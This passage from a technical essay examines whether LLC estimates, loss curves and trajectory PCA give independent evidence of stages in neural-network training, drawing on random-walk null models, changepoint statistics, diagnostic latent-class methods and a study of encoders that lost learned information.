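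If an analyst measures the baseline on a small sample and also plots that measurement on the loss curve, a reading that is too low by chance puts a dip in the loss curve and a bump in the LLC curve at the same step. Using the same examples for the baseline and the sampled losses cancels most of this error.

Hoogland's team reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so the sampler used the same batches and injected the same noise each time. They report that this smooths the LLC curve without changing its overall shape. It also makes the errors at neighbouring checkpoints similar, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the errors are small.

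### How reliable the estimates are away from a minimum

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the LLC to reinforcement learning and still requires a local minimum. At other points the estimator still returns a number, but there is no true value for it to estimate.

That number is sometimes negative, which must be wrong because the volume exponent that defines the LLC is positive. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks that learn to satisfy physical equations, explains that a negative estimate means the sampler spent much of its time at weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, so the checkpoint was not a minimum. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates for a very small network when the sampler moved into a different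 region with lower loss. A smaller sampler step made this less likely but required more steps. The researchers kept the same settings for the whole run because they couldn't predict which regions training would visit.

Milder errors have no such warning sign, because an estimate of 0.35 in place of 0.45 looks reasonable. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares two samplers by estimating the LLC of individual attention heads throughout training, with step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. The standard sampler gave less consistent curves across step sizes than one that rescales its steps. When the step was too large, the rescaling sampler returned no number, whereas the standard one could return plausible but inaccurate estimates.

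Lau and colleagues found that too small a step leads to underestimates, because the sampler doesn't have time to spread out, and too large a step leads to overestimates. They also warn that if γ is too large, its pull can outweigh the loss, so the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. When sampling goes wrong, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10 and a smaller step. Hoogland's team used a γ of at least 100 for their language models. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ keeps the sampler closer to the checkpoint and reduces bias but makes the estimates noisier, while too small an nβ lets the sampler cross into another basin.

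The same settings are unlikely to suit every checkpoint. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the right step size varies with the local geometry, even between regions of the same network's weights, and that settings tuned once for a whole batch of experiments may give poor estimates in some of them. Hoogland's team found that settings that worked at the end of training could fail earlier, so they also checked some earlier checkpoints. This matters for the argument from agreement because the estimator is most likely to go wrong when the geometry is changing quickly, which is also when the loss and the outputs are likely to be changing.

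Even so, there is good evidence that the LLC estimate is more than the loss in another form. Some of it comes from deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices and whose exact learning coefficient is known from theory. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million weights, both at exact minima and at the approximate minima reached by training. This supports the estimator near a minimum, where D is small, but not at a checkpoint halfway down a slope.

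The same researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various step sizes, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. In most runs the training loss fell to zero, but the LLC estimate still differed between runs. It was lower in runs with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum, and those runs also had higher test accuracy. An excess loss close to zero can't explain these differences.

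The LLC estimate can also fall along with the loss, as in the third stage of Hoogland's language model, where the estimate fell by 1.57 and the loss by 0.18. If the estimate merely reflected how far training had left to go, it should have risen. This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule the objection out entirely, because D is the excess over a nearby minimum, not over the final loss. D can grow while the total loss falls if the network enters a steeper part of the landscape.

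Hoogland and colleagues conjecture a more specific cause for part of the LLC's fall in the regression model. During the model's third and fourth stages, many weights in its final normalisation layer (which rescales the network's internal signals) went to zero, so the outputs no longer depended on many of the other weights. Such a change should lower a measure of complexity, and they observed it without using the sampler.

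They also tested whether the LLC estimate merely tracks curvature, as the formula for a very strong pull would suggest, and found that it did not. Early in the regression model's second stage, the estimate and the curvature rose together. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the estimate kept rising, and the curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries. Either the pull wasn't strong enough for the approximation to hold, or something besides curvature was affecting the estimate. The comparison left out the squared length of the gradient. Plotting it for the same checkpoints would be an easy way to find out how much of each plateau comes from the loss term.

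Further checks support the stability that Hoogland's team report under a strong pull. In the regression model, the estimates varied across sampler seeds with an average standard deviation of only 4.2, and changing the batch size or reusing batches made little difference. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to have produced the main plateaus, but none of these checks would rule out a loss term like the one in the one-weight example.

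The researchers call it an open problem why the estimator works so well far from a minimum. One possibility they raise is that the network is close to equilibrium in a landscape other than the loss landscape, and that the estimator gives the LLC of that landscape. If so, the estimates would have a meaning of their own in mid-training. Until someone identifies such a landscape, it seems safest to treat a mid-training estimate as a useful measure of how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, with an unknown contribution from the loss at the checkpoint.

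### The loss as a function of the outputs

The link between the loss and trajectory PCA is simpler. Suppose the network trains on squared error and the analyst uses the same inputs for both detectors. Let a be the vector of outputs that PCA analyses, y the vector of right answers, and N the number of outputs. The loss is

L = ‖a − y‖²/N

which is the squared distance from the outputs to a fixed target, divided by N. As training moves the outputs along their path, the loss curve records how far away the target is. If the outputs change by a small amount Δa, the loss changes by

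ΔL ≈ (2/N)·(a − y)·Δa

where the dot between the two vectors is their inner product. The approximation omits only ‖Δa‖²/N, which is negligible for small changes.

If a network has two outputs at (3, 4) and the target is (0, 0), the loss, measured as squared distance, is 25. Moving the outputs by (−0.3, −0.4), straight towards the target, lowers the loss to 20.25. A move of the same length at right angles, by (0.4, −0.3), raises it only to 25.25. If the outputs stayed exactly on the circle of radius 5 around the target, the loss wouldn't change at all, however far they travelled.

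In Carroll's experiments the outputs have 8,192 dimensions, but at any moment only one direction in that space affects this squared error to first order. Movement at right angles to that direction leaves the loss unchanged, even when it matters. For example, a network might get better at one group of sequences and worse at another by the same amount, or replace one kind of mistake with another. Trajectory PCA can detect these changes only if they are large enough to appear in the leading components.

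With the loss used for language models, some changes in the outputs don't affect the loss. Hoogland and colleagues analysed logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but PCA would still record it as movement. The extra sensitivity is a drawback here, because the path turns even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

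Whether a loss curve shows a change also depends on the data used to compute it. Carroll and colleagues trained their transformers on sequences from a fixed number of linear rules. A model can solve this problem with a general method that works for any rule, or by memorising the rules in the training set. At intermediate numbers of rules, the outputs first moved towards the general solution and then turned towards the memorised one. The second principal component separated the two solutions without the analysts having to specify either. The turn also appeared in the loss on sequences with new rules, which fell and then rose again. A changepoint search on one loss curve can therefore miss an event that is easy to find on another.

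The formula for ΔL also helps distinguish two kinds of speed-up. The slope of the loss curve depends on the distance to the target, the speed of the outputs, and the angle between their motion and the direction to the target. The vertices of a path depend only on its shape. If everything the network is learning speeds up together, the loss curve gets steeper but the path keeps its shape, so the speed-up creates no new vertex. If only one part speeds up, the outputs also change direction, and both detectors may respond.

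Cusps are less robust because their definition depends on speed. If the outputs travel along a straight line, slow to a halt and start again, the first two derivatives of the path can both be zero, as they are for t³ at t = 0. The path then meets the formal condition for a cusp without turning, and the loss has a plateau at the same step. In practice, Hoogland's team looked for sharp changes of direction, which should exclude most such cases.

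Forms are the best evidence that trajectory PCA provides information beyond the loss. The first version of Hoogland's study includes a simple model of how a form could arise. In this model, the network can quickly learn an approximate rule for some of the inputs. The loss then splits into the distance from that rule, which falls quickly, and the error on the remaining inputs, which falls slowly. Once the network is as close to the rule as it will get, its path circles that solution for a while, which produces the form. The total loss keeps falling during this time because the error on the other inputs is still decreasing.

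The language model's path had two forms, and the distance from its outputs to each of them also levelled off for a time, while the test loss kept falling smoothly. A search for bends in the total loss would have found little there. But in the simple model, the form and the loss result from the same gradient acting on the same outputs, so anything that disturbs those outputs can affect both.

### Which pairs share the most

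The loss and the LLC have the most in common. Both use the checkpoint's weights, labels and the loss function, and in Hoogland's study they also share a time axis and a smoothing method. The LLC estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the loss at neighbouring weights, and the ResNet18 runs show that the neighbouring losses can add valuable information. But when a bend in the loss coincides with a plateau in the LLC, some of the agreement may come from the term they share, and the analyst should estimate how much before counting them as two pieces of evidence.

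The network's outputs and the labels determine the loss exactly, so the loss curve adds no information about the network beyond the full outputs on the same inputs. Trajectory PCA uses those outputs too, but discards some of their information when it keeps only a few components. If most of the movement is towards the target, the first component will largely repeat the loss curve, so agreement between a bend in the loss and a turn in that component is close to a repeated measurement. A turn in a direction that hardly affects the loss is better evidence of something new.

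Of the three detectors, the LLC and trajectory PCA have the least in common. PCA uses no labels, loss function or neighbouring weights, and before smoothing, the LLC estimate at one checkpoint uses no other checkpoint. Nothing in the LLC formula corresponds to the vertices in the PCA path. When an LLC plateau coincides with a form, the match is therefore harder to explain by a shared calculation than when a plateau coincides with a bend in the loss.

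The two detectors are still connected through the network itself. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step Δw moves the outputs by about J·Δw. With squared error and small remaining errors, the curvature of the loss is about (2/N)·JᵀJ. If the outputs become more sensitive to the weights, the curvature in the region the LLC sampler explores increases, and training steps of the same size move the outputs further. If only some outputs become more sensitive, the path of the outputs can also change direction. Using separate evaluation data for the two detectors would remove any sampling error they share, but not this connection, because both would still measure the same network.

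## Agreement that appears without any stages

Detectors might agree because they measure the same network. Applying them to a null model, a process that has no stages by construction, can show how often they agree when there is no boundary to find. For trajectory PCA, the usual null model is a random walk, and the result can be calculated exactly.

### Why the path of a random walk turns

In a random walk, each step adds a random displacement that is unrelated to the earlier ones:

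x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

Here x_t is the position after t steps in a space with d dimensions, and the displacement ξ_t has mean zero. The rule is the same at every step, so the walk has no stages. Yet Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that when d is much larger than the number of steps n, every long walk traces practically the same smooth curve under PCA.

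The proof uses a table of the overlaps (inner products) between every pair of positions. After the mean position is subtracted, the table's eigenvectors show how each principal component rises and falls over time. In a space with very many dimensions, two random displacements are almost perpendicular, so their overlap is close to zero. The overlap between x_s and x_t is then the number of displacements they share, which is the smaller of s and t, regardless of the random directions taken.

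The inverse of this table is a matrix with 2 along the diagonal (except in one corner) and −1 on either side. Applied to a list of numbers, it compares each number with its two neighbours, much as a second derivative does. The curves that keep their shape under a second derivative include waves, and in this case the waves are cosines:

component k at step t ∝ (1/k) · cos(πkt/n)

share of the variance = 6/(π²k²)

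Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the simulated curves mostly differed from the predicted curves by less than the width of the plotted line. The result still holds when steps are larger in some directions than in others, as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps.

The first component moves steadily from one end to the other. The second reverses direction halfway through the walk, and the third reverses at one third and two thirds. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Its vertex is at the halfway point. Other pairs give more elaborate loops, known as Lissajous curves.

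These turns depend on where the walk ends. If an analyst drops the second half of the walk and runs PCA again, the turn in the second component moves from one half to one quarter of the original length. A turn caused by an event in training should stay near the same step, so analysts can check for this by rerunning PCA on a shortened run, which takes little compute.

The fractions are measured in checkpoints, which need not be evenly spaced. Suppose a walk moves equally far between neighbouring checkpoints, and the checkpoints are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the step, from step 100 to step 50,000. The halfway turn then falls at about step 2,200, rather than about step 25,000 as it would with even spacing. In real runs, Carroll and colleagues found that evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different component curves from logarithmically spaced ones.

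A form is harder to produce than a single turn because it needs a vertex or cusp in every two-dimensional plot. At the halfway point of an ideal random walk, two of the three plots of the first three components have a vertex, but the plot of the third component against the first has an inflection point instead. An ideal random walk therefore narrowly fails to produce a form, which suggests that requiring a vertex or cusp in all three plots excludes some false alarms.

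One of the checks that Hoogland and colleagues apply to their forms is less useful, because the random walk passes it exactly. The check is that, at the time of a form, each component should either be turning or have the same value as the form's coordinate. The language model passed approximately, with values of 109, −31 and 33 against coordinates of 99, −21 and 33. At the random walk's halfway point, the circles that fit the two vertices have the same centre, where all three coordinates are zero. The second component is turning at that moment, and the first and third are both zero.

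The equations behind the check also imply that an exact form is possible only where all three components stop changing at the same time. The researchers saw no such point in the full path, so the forms they report are approximate. Simulations could estimate how often a process without stages would produce equally good approximations.

### Other smooth processes

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that PCA produces waves from many kinds of smooth data that contain no oscillation, not only from random walks. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that slow change over time or space is enough to produce these waves. They warn that plots of the leading components against each other often have shapes that seem meaningful. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, by hardmath123,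 gives an early example from a 1994 book on human genetics, in which PCA of genetic data showed periodic patterns.

Small differences in timing can also create a turn. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case in which many neurons produce the same signal z(t), each with its own strength a and a small time shift τ:

a · z(t + τ) ≈ a · z(t) + a·τ · z′(t)

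Suppose that a group of a network's outputs all make the same smooth change, z, at slightly different times. If they changed at the same time, one component would describe them all. The differences in timing add a second component, proportional to the slope of the signal, z′. The slope is greatest in the middle of the change, so the second component rises until then and falls afterward. Its turning point marks the middle of one change, but an analyst might mistake it for the border between two stages.

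PCA of a random walk produces a turn in the second component at the middle of the run. If the walk moves faster for part of its length, the turn shifts towards that part. In a network that learns gradually but at an uneven pace, the loss would also tend to fall fastest when the network is moving fastest. The two detectors can therefore agree because a speed-up has moved a turn that PCA would have produced anyway.

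### What the shares of variance show

The first three components account for similar shares of the variance in the random walk and in the two models that Hoogland's team trained:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, in theory | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Regression model | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The language model's figures are strikingly close to the theory. The regression model has only about half the predicted share in its second component.

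Training can closely match a random walk without being one. The gradient pushes a network towards lower loss, whereas a random walk has no preferred direction. Dyer and Kording point out that very different data can have similar principal components. Hoogland's team also plotted each component over time next to those of a simulated random walk, and many of the components resembled waves for only part of training. They conclude that wave-like components should be the null hypothesis, but that a plot containing them can still be meaningful.

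Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made a similar comparison for the weights of an image classifier, ResNet-50. The components' shares of the variance resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift in one direction. In the middle of training, the paths looked almost identical to a random walk's, except that the first component had more of the variance and the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. A simple linear classifier behaved more like a random walk that is pulled back towards a central point. These comparisons used weights, so they may not hold for a network's outputs.

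The shares also can't show that stages exist. A random walk has no stages, yet three components capture 83 per cent of its variance, so a high share doesn't mean that the network's development is simple. The shares don't depend on the order of the checkpoints either, so shuffling the checkpoints before running PCA would scramble any stages but leave every share the same.

Running PCA on several training runs together is more informative. Carroll's team did this with 24 transformers, and the top two components captured 27.5 per cent of the variance. That is less than the 76 per cent for a single random walk, but well above the 7 per cent or so expected from 24 independent walks of equal size from a common start, which would each move in their own directions. The transformers' outputs must therefore have moved in partly shared directions, which is unsurprising for networks that started from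 the same weights and learned related tasks. This is evidence of common development, but it doesn't show that the development comes in stages.

### One bowl, three detectors

A random walk has no loss to minimise, so it can test only trajectory PCA. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse a walk that a bowl-shaped loss pulls towards its minimum:

x_t = (1 − α) · x_{t−1} + ξ_t

The constant α sets how strongly the slope pulls the walk towards the minimum. In a space with many dimensions, the walk wanders indefinitely around the minimum at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) times the length of a typical random displacement. At that distance, the random displacements push it outwards as strongly as the slope pulls it in.

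With α = 0.01, the distance is about 7.1. A walk that starts ten times as far away moves towards the minimum for roughly 230 steps before its motion becomes mostly random. The loss depends on the squared distance, so it falls steeply and then levels off. The path first runs almost straight towards the minimum and then changes direction.

An LLC estimate would probably change at about the same time. In the earlier one-weight bowl example, excess loss at the checkpoint lowers the estimate. This excess shrinks as the walk approaches the minimum, so the estimate rises and then plateaus. All three detectors could therefore place a boundary near the same step, even though the bowl and the rule for moving through it never changed. As with a speed-up, this agreement is a joint false alarm only if a boundary has to mark a reorganisation.

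### False changepoints in autocorrelated series

Changepoint searches can also produce false boundaries when the noise in a series is autocorrelated. Many standard methods assume that the noise at one point is independent of the noise at the next. Training curves often violate this assumption because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one, so a network that is doing slightly worse than its trend is likely to still be doing worse a little later.

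Suppose an analyst compares the average loss before and after some step, in a series with no real change. If the noise is independent, the averages settle down quickly as readings accumulate, and the analyst can set a threshold that gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time. Now let each deviation carry over a fraction φ of the one before. Over long stretches, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

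(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

If φ = 0.5, the variance is three times what the analyst assumed, and the same threshold gives false alarms about 26 per cent of the time. At φ = 0.9, the variance is 19 times as large and the false-alarm rate is about 65 per cent. Searching every step and keeping the largest difference raises the false-alarm rate further.

The analyst can correct for autocorrelation by including it when estimating the variance of the averages, then raising the threshold to match. The analyst can also model the autocorrelation and search for changes in the residuals. Some methods fit the autocorrelation and the changepoints together. Another option is to set the threshold from many simulated series without changes, made by resampling long blocks of the noise so that neighbouring readings stay together.

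These corrections do not reliably distinguish slow drift from real change. A real jump in the loss makes readings on the same side of it resemble each other, which looks like autocorrelation. A correction estimated from the whole series may then be too strong and hide the jump. As φ approaches 1, the noise approaches a random walk and the corrected threshold grows without limit. Analysing the change from one checkpoint to the next helps in that case.

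Correcting the noise also doesn't help if the assumed curve has the wrong shape. A search that fits straight segments to a smoothly bending loss curve will report breaks even without noise.

Smoothing adds autocorrelation of its own, which matters for the plateau search on the LLC. Independent noise smoothed with a Gaussian kernel has a peak or trough about once every 2.6 standard deviations of the kernel on average, and a plateau search would mark every one of these. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve with a Gaussian process, for which the exact spacing would differ.

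A strong trend makes this less likely, because noise rarely cancels a steep slope. The risk is greatest where the LLC curve is nearly flat, as it often is late in training. Hoogland's team saw signs that the language model's last stage might divide further, but they drew no conclusion because the LLC estimates were so noisy by then.

### How often unrelated points would match

The agreement expected from coincidence alone is easy to calculate. Suppose the forms were unrelated to the LLC boundaries, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic time axis from step 100 to the end of the run. The chance that one form matches is then the share of that axis that lies close to a boundary.

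For the language model, the boundaries were at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and the forms at 7,000 and 17,700. Both forms lie within 8 per cent of a boundary. A window that wide around one boundary covers

2 · ln(1.08) / ln(50,000/100) ≈ 2.5 per cent

of the axis. The four windows together cover about 10 per cent, so two randomly placed forms would both match about 1 per cent of the time.

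The agreement is much less impressive for the regression model. Its first boundary is at step 1,000 and the nearest form is at step 2,500, so they match only if the tolerance is at least a factor of 2.5. At that tolerance, the windows around the model's four boundaries cover about 62 per cent of the axis. All four forms fall inside these windows, but four random points would too about 15 per cent of the time. A stricter tolerance doesn't help much. Two of the forms are within 19 per cent of a boundary, but at least two of four random points would be that close about 13 per cent of the time.

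These figures depend on arbitrary choices. If the random points are spread evenly over steps instead of their logarithms, the regression model's windows cover 97 per cent of the run. If the logarithmic axis starts at step 1, they cover 40 per cent. Loosening the tolerance on the LLC slope adds boundaries, which makes every form more likely to match one.

The language model's result is fairly good evidence that its forms and boundaries are related. It is much weaker evidence for stages, because real detections aren't spread evenly over training. The detectors work on smooth curves from the same run, and these curves tend to change most at certain times. A fair test needs data with these features but no stages.

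### Null models that keep more of the training run

Each null model preserves some features of a real run and destroys others:

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly placed points | Number of reports | Usual timing of reports; every link between detectors |
| Each output's values shuffled over time | The range of values of each output | Smoothness; links between outputs |
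| Random walk passed through PCA | Gradual accumulation of changes | Learning; any link to the loss or LLC |
| Simulated smooth training passed through every detector | Smoothness, falling loss, checkpoints, settings and shared calculations | Reorganisations |
| Detector reports paired across seeds | Each detector's usual timing; effects of the data and training schedule | Coincidences specific to one run |

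Shuffling the data is a common way to test whether principal components are larger than chance would produce. It works poorly here because it destroys the smoothness that causes the problem. A random walk would pass this test easily, since its first component is far larger than any in the shuffled data.

Simulated training is the most direct way to measure joint false alarms. The simulation needs weights, outputs and a loss, or the LLC estimator has nothing to sample. A simple choice is a model whose outputs are linear in its weights, trained on squared error. Its loss is a single bowl in many dimensions, with constant curvature. The analyst trains this model many times with noisy gradients, saves checkpoints at the same steps as in the real run, and applies every detector with its original settings. The proportion of simulated runs in which the detectors agree at least as closely as in the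 real run estimates how often they agree without a reorganisation.

The curvatures of the bowl should be chosen carefully, because if a few directions are much steeper than the rest, the model learns them one after another and its loss falls in steps, which some researchers would call stages. Many closely spaced curvatures give a smoother curve. The analyst should also include runs that speed up and slow down, and choose settings that roughly reproduce the real loss curve. Otherwise the detectors may flag nothing only because the simulation was too easy. Even then, a single bowl is a much simpler landscape than a transformer's, so a low rate of agreement would rule out only the kinds of gradual learning that the simulation contains.

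An analyst can avoid simulating a network by taking the LLC boundaries from a run with one seed and the forms from a run with another, then measuring how closely they match. Boundaries and forms from the same run should match more closely than this if the detectors respond to something that happened at a particular time in that run.

If the matches are equally good across runs, the agreement may come from the training setup and analysis that the runs share, or from real stages that occur at the same steps every time. The test therefore works only if the timing of the stages varies between runs. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar stage divisions across independent runs, which is some evidence that the stages are real but leaves less variation for this test to use.

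A better match within runs would show that the two detectors share something specific to each run. This could be a boundary whose timing varies, or a brief spike in the loss that disturbed both detectors.

The first version of Hoogland's study has five runs of the regression model, enough for a small test. The five sets of LLC boundaries can be paired with the five sets of forms in 120 ways, and only one of those ways puts each run's boundaries with its own forms. If that pairing gave the closest agreement, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 120. The language model has only one run in that version, so its much closer agreement can't be tested this way without training more copies.

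## Tests in which the true transition is known

Runs without stages can show how often detectors agree on a boundary that isn't there. Applying three detectors to ordinary training runs and comparing their results can't provide the same information, because no amount of such data can show whether the detectors' errors are independent.

### Why more agreement data doesn't help

Suppose three detectors each report whether a stretch of training contains a boundary. Their answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so only seven frequencies are free to vary. A model that assumes the detectors' errors are independent also has seven unknowns: the share of stretches that contain a boundary, each detector's hit rate (how often it reports a real boundary) and each detector's false-alarm rate. Because the model has as many unknowns as there are free frequencies, it will often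 fit perfectly even if the errors are not independent.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate tests for a disease that has no gold standard test, one that is always right. Hui and Walter (1980) show in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that R tests in one population give 2^R − 1 free frequencies and 2R + 1 unknowns.

The earlier example of an artefact that sets off all three detectors in 15 per cent of the cases without a boundary shows how badly this can go wrong. If half of all stretches contain a boundary, all three detectors report one 33.1 per cent of the time, and none does 35.8 per cent of the time. A model with independent errors reproduces these frequencies, and those of the other six patterns, exactly:

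| | Truth | Model with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches that contain a boundary | 50% | 56% |
| Hit rate of each detector | 80% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate of each detector | 20% | 6.8% |
| Probability of a boundary if all three report one | 77% | 99.96% |

An analyst using this model would be almost certain of the boundaries it finds, even though nearly a quarter of them would be false. More data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model already fits perfectly.

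*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the three-test case and concludes that the estimates have no basis when independence fails. Albert and Dodd (2004) show in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that, in models that allow for dependence, assuming the wrong kind can bias the estimates. They also show that with few tests, the data may not be enough to tell which kind is right.

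A fourth detector would give 15 frequencies for 9 unknowns, which leaves some room to test the assumption. But Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found that the usual checks work poorly even then. They simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, in which only the first two tests had dependent errors, and only among people with the disease. One standard check measures the correlations between tests that a model with independent errors fails to explain. It flagged a problem in 74 per cent of the datasets, but it identified the right pair in only 12 per cent and wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests in 65 per cent. The extra agreement between the first two tests tended to raise their estimated accuracy in the fitted model, so it overestimated their hit rates.

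Hui and Walter's solution is to use two populations in which the disease is not equally common but each test has the same error rates in both. Two tests then give six frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns. They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. Among 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. The match is reassuring, although those patients came from the same sanatorium study.

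The method still assumes independent errors, which Hui and Walter consider reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests are a less obvious case. The method would also be hard to apply to training runs. An analyst would need two groups of runs with different numbers of boundaries but the same false-alarm rates, and whatever makes boundaries more common in one group probably also changes those rates.

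### Counting joint errors

In a known-answer test, researchers establish when a transition occurs without using the detectors they are testing. They can then separate the stretches with a boundary from those without one, and count the detectors' joint errors in each group. For two of the detectors in the artefact example, 1,000 stretches of each kind would give roughly these counts:

| | Both report | Only A reports | Only B reports | Neither reports |
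|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary present | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| No boundary | 153 | 47 | 47 | 753 |

The covariance measures the dependence within a row. It is the rate at which both detectors report a boundary, minus the rate expected if they were independent:

covariance = P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B)

In the first row, the covariance is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the detectors miss real boundaries independently. In the second, it is 0.153 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.113, and the largest possible value is 0.16. Dividing 0.113 by the square root of P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)) gives a correlation of 0.71. The two rows must be analyzed separately because any two detectors that respond to real boundaries will be correlated in the pooled data. Ausvet's *Compare two tests*, an online calculator for diagnostic studies, likewise gives separate covariances for infected and uninfected populations.

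With three detectors, an analyst can skip the correlations and count how often all three report a boundary in each group. In the example, they do so in about 512 of 1,000 stretches with a boundary and 150 of 1,000 without. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of 3.4 without assuming that the detectors are independent.

This doesn't require a very large sample. In 100 stretches without a boundary, the artefact would cause about 15 triple false alarms, while independent detectors would produce about one. If no triple false alarms occurred, their true rate would probably be below 3 per cent, so with the same hit rates the likelihood ratio would be at least 17. The stretches should come from many runs, though, because errors within one run are likely to be similar.

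Knowing the true answer for only some cases may be enough. The National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* describes follow-up work by Albert and Dodd, who found that if even a small percentage of patients have a gold-standard result, the assumed form of dependence hardly affects the estimates. This may not apply to training-dynamics detectors, because those patients belong to the same study as everyone else, while networks with known transitions are usually much smaller and simpler than the ones researchers want to understand.

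### Encoders that lost what they had learned

Nilotpal Kakati's *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, published in October 2026, is a known-answer test in which many signals were wrong together. Kakati trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features, on simulated images of particle showers. Each image depends on three factors, the particle's energy and two coordinates for the shower's shape, plus random detail. The training method, LeJEPA, uses no labels. It trains the encoder to give similar outputs for two images with the same factors but different random detail, while keeping its outputs overall close to a standard bell-shaped distribution.

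Because the factors were known, Kakati could measure how well a linear formula recovered them from the features at each checkpoint. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this score rose, dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. Across 28 declining runs, it peaked at a median of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, and ended at 0.77. Two nonlinear methods also showed the drop, although another method might still recover what seems lost. Nearly every decline affected the same combination of the three factors.

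Meanwhile, the loss kept falling. Kakati tracked ten other signals that need no labels, such as the effective rank, which measures how evenly the features spread over directions. Eight of the eleven signals made the declining runs look better than comparable runs without a decline at every checkpoint after the onset. One correctly showed the runs without a decline as better, and the loss and one other signal gave mixed results.

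Anyone who counted those eight signals as independent evidence would have been very confident in the wrong conclusion. Several of them summarise how the features spread out, and features can spread more evenly while carrying less information about the image. The signals agreed on which runs were better rather than on the step at which a boundary occurred, but counting related measurements separately can create false confidence in either case.

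The changepoint methods took their alarm thresholds from control runs that didn't decline, and an epoch was 500 batches of new images. Three signals share the best result mentioned earlier, timely alarms in 9 of 26 declines, but they differed in how often they also gave an alarm in the 13 runs without a decline:

| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
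| SIGReg, the part of the loss that controls the distribution of outputs | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ, which measures how quickly the feature spectrum falls off | 9 | 5 |
| TwoNN, an estimate of the features' dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |

The training loss gave a timely alarm in only 4 of the 26 declines. Hindsight makes the signals look better in the table, but the scoring also makes them look worse in one respect, because a false alarm could come at any point in a run while a timely one had to come near the onset. Dividing the timely-alarm rate by the false-alarm rate therefore wouldn't give a proper likelihood ratio.

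One signal, LiDAR, did much better because of a mistake in grouping the images. LiDAR discounts the variation within each group of images and measures how evenly the differences between groups spread over the feature directions. The images in a group should share all three factors, as the training pairs do, but in Kakati's first evaluation they shared only the energy, and each image had a new shape. LiDAR therefore discounted differences in shape, so most of the remaining difference between groups came from energy.

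When an encoder became worse at representing energy, this dominant direction weakened, the other directions made up a larger share of the spectrum, and LiDAR rose. With these groups, two of the changepoint methods flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. With the correct groups and the same settings, they flagged at most one decline in time. To check the explanation, Kakati added noise to the features of runs that hadn't declined. Noise in the energy direction set off timely alarms in 12 to 14 of 21 runs, while noise in the shape direction set off none.

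The accidental detector is not practical as a monitor, because building the groups requires knowing the factors in advance and because a rise in LiDAR would normally count as an improvement. But the formula was the same in both cases, so a detector's error rates depend on its inputs as well as its formula. Error rates measured for trajectory PCA on one set of inputs may be a poor guide to its error rates on another.

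The study is limited to one image generator, small encoders and a simplified version of one training method. A different method produced no declines in ten runs on the same images. The study doesn't test the LLC or trajectory PCA. The event it examines is a loss of readable information, which may leave different traces from the gain of a new ability.

Kakati reports results for each signal separately, so we can't tell how often two signals missed the same decline. Different signals may tend to miss declines in the same runs, since six of SIGReg's nine timely alarms came from runs with a wider output network, as did all the timely alarms that TwoNN gained from a second way of setting thresholds.

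### Transitions that theory predicts

Tests closer to the three detectors use networks simple enough for mathematicians to work out the stages. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues study a network that compresses six inputs, only one of them active at a time, into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane. They prove that certain arrangements, in which the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon, are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero.

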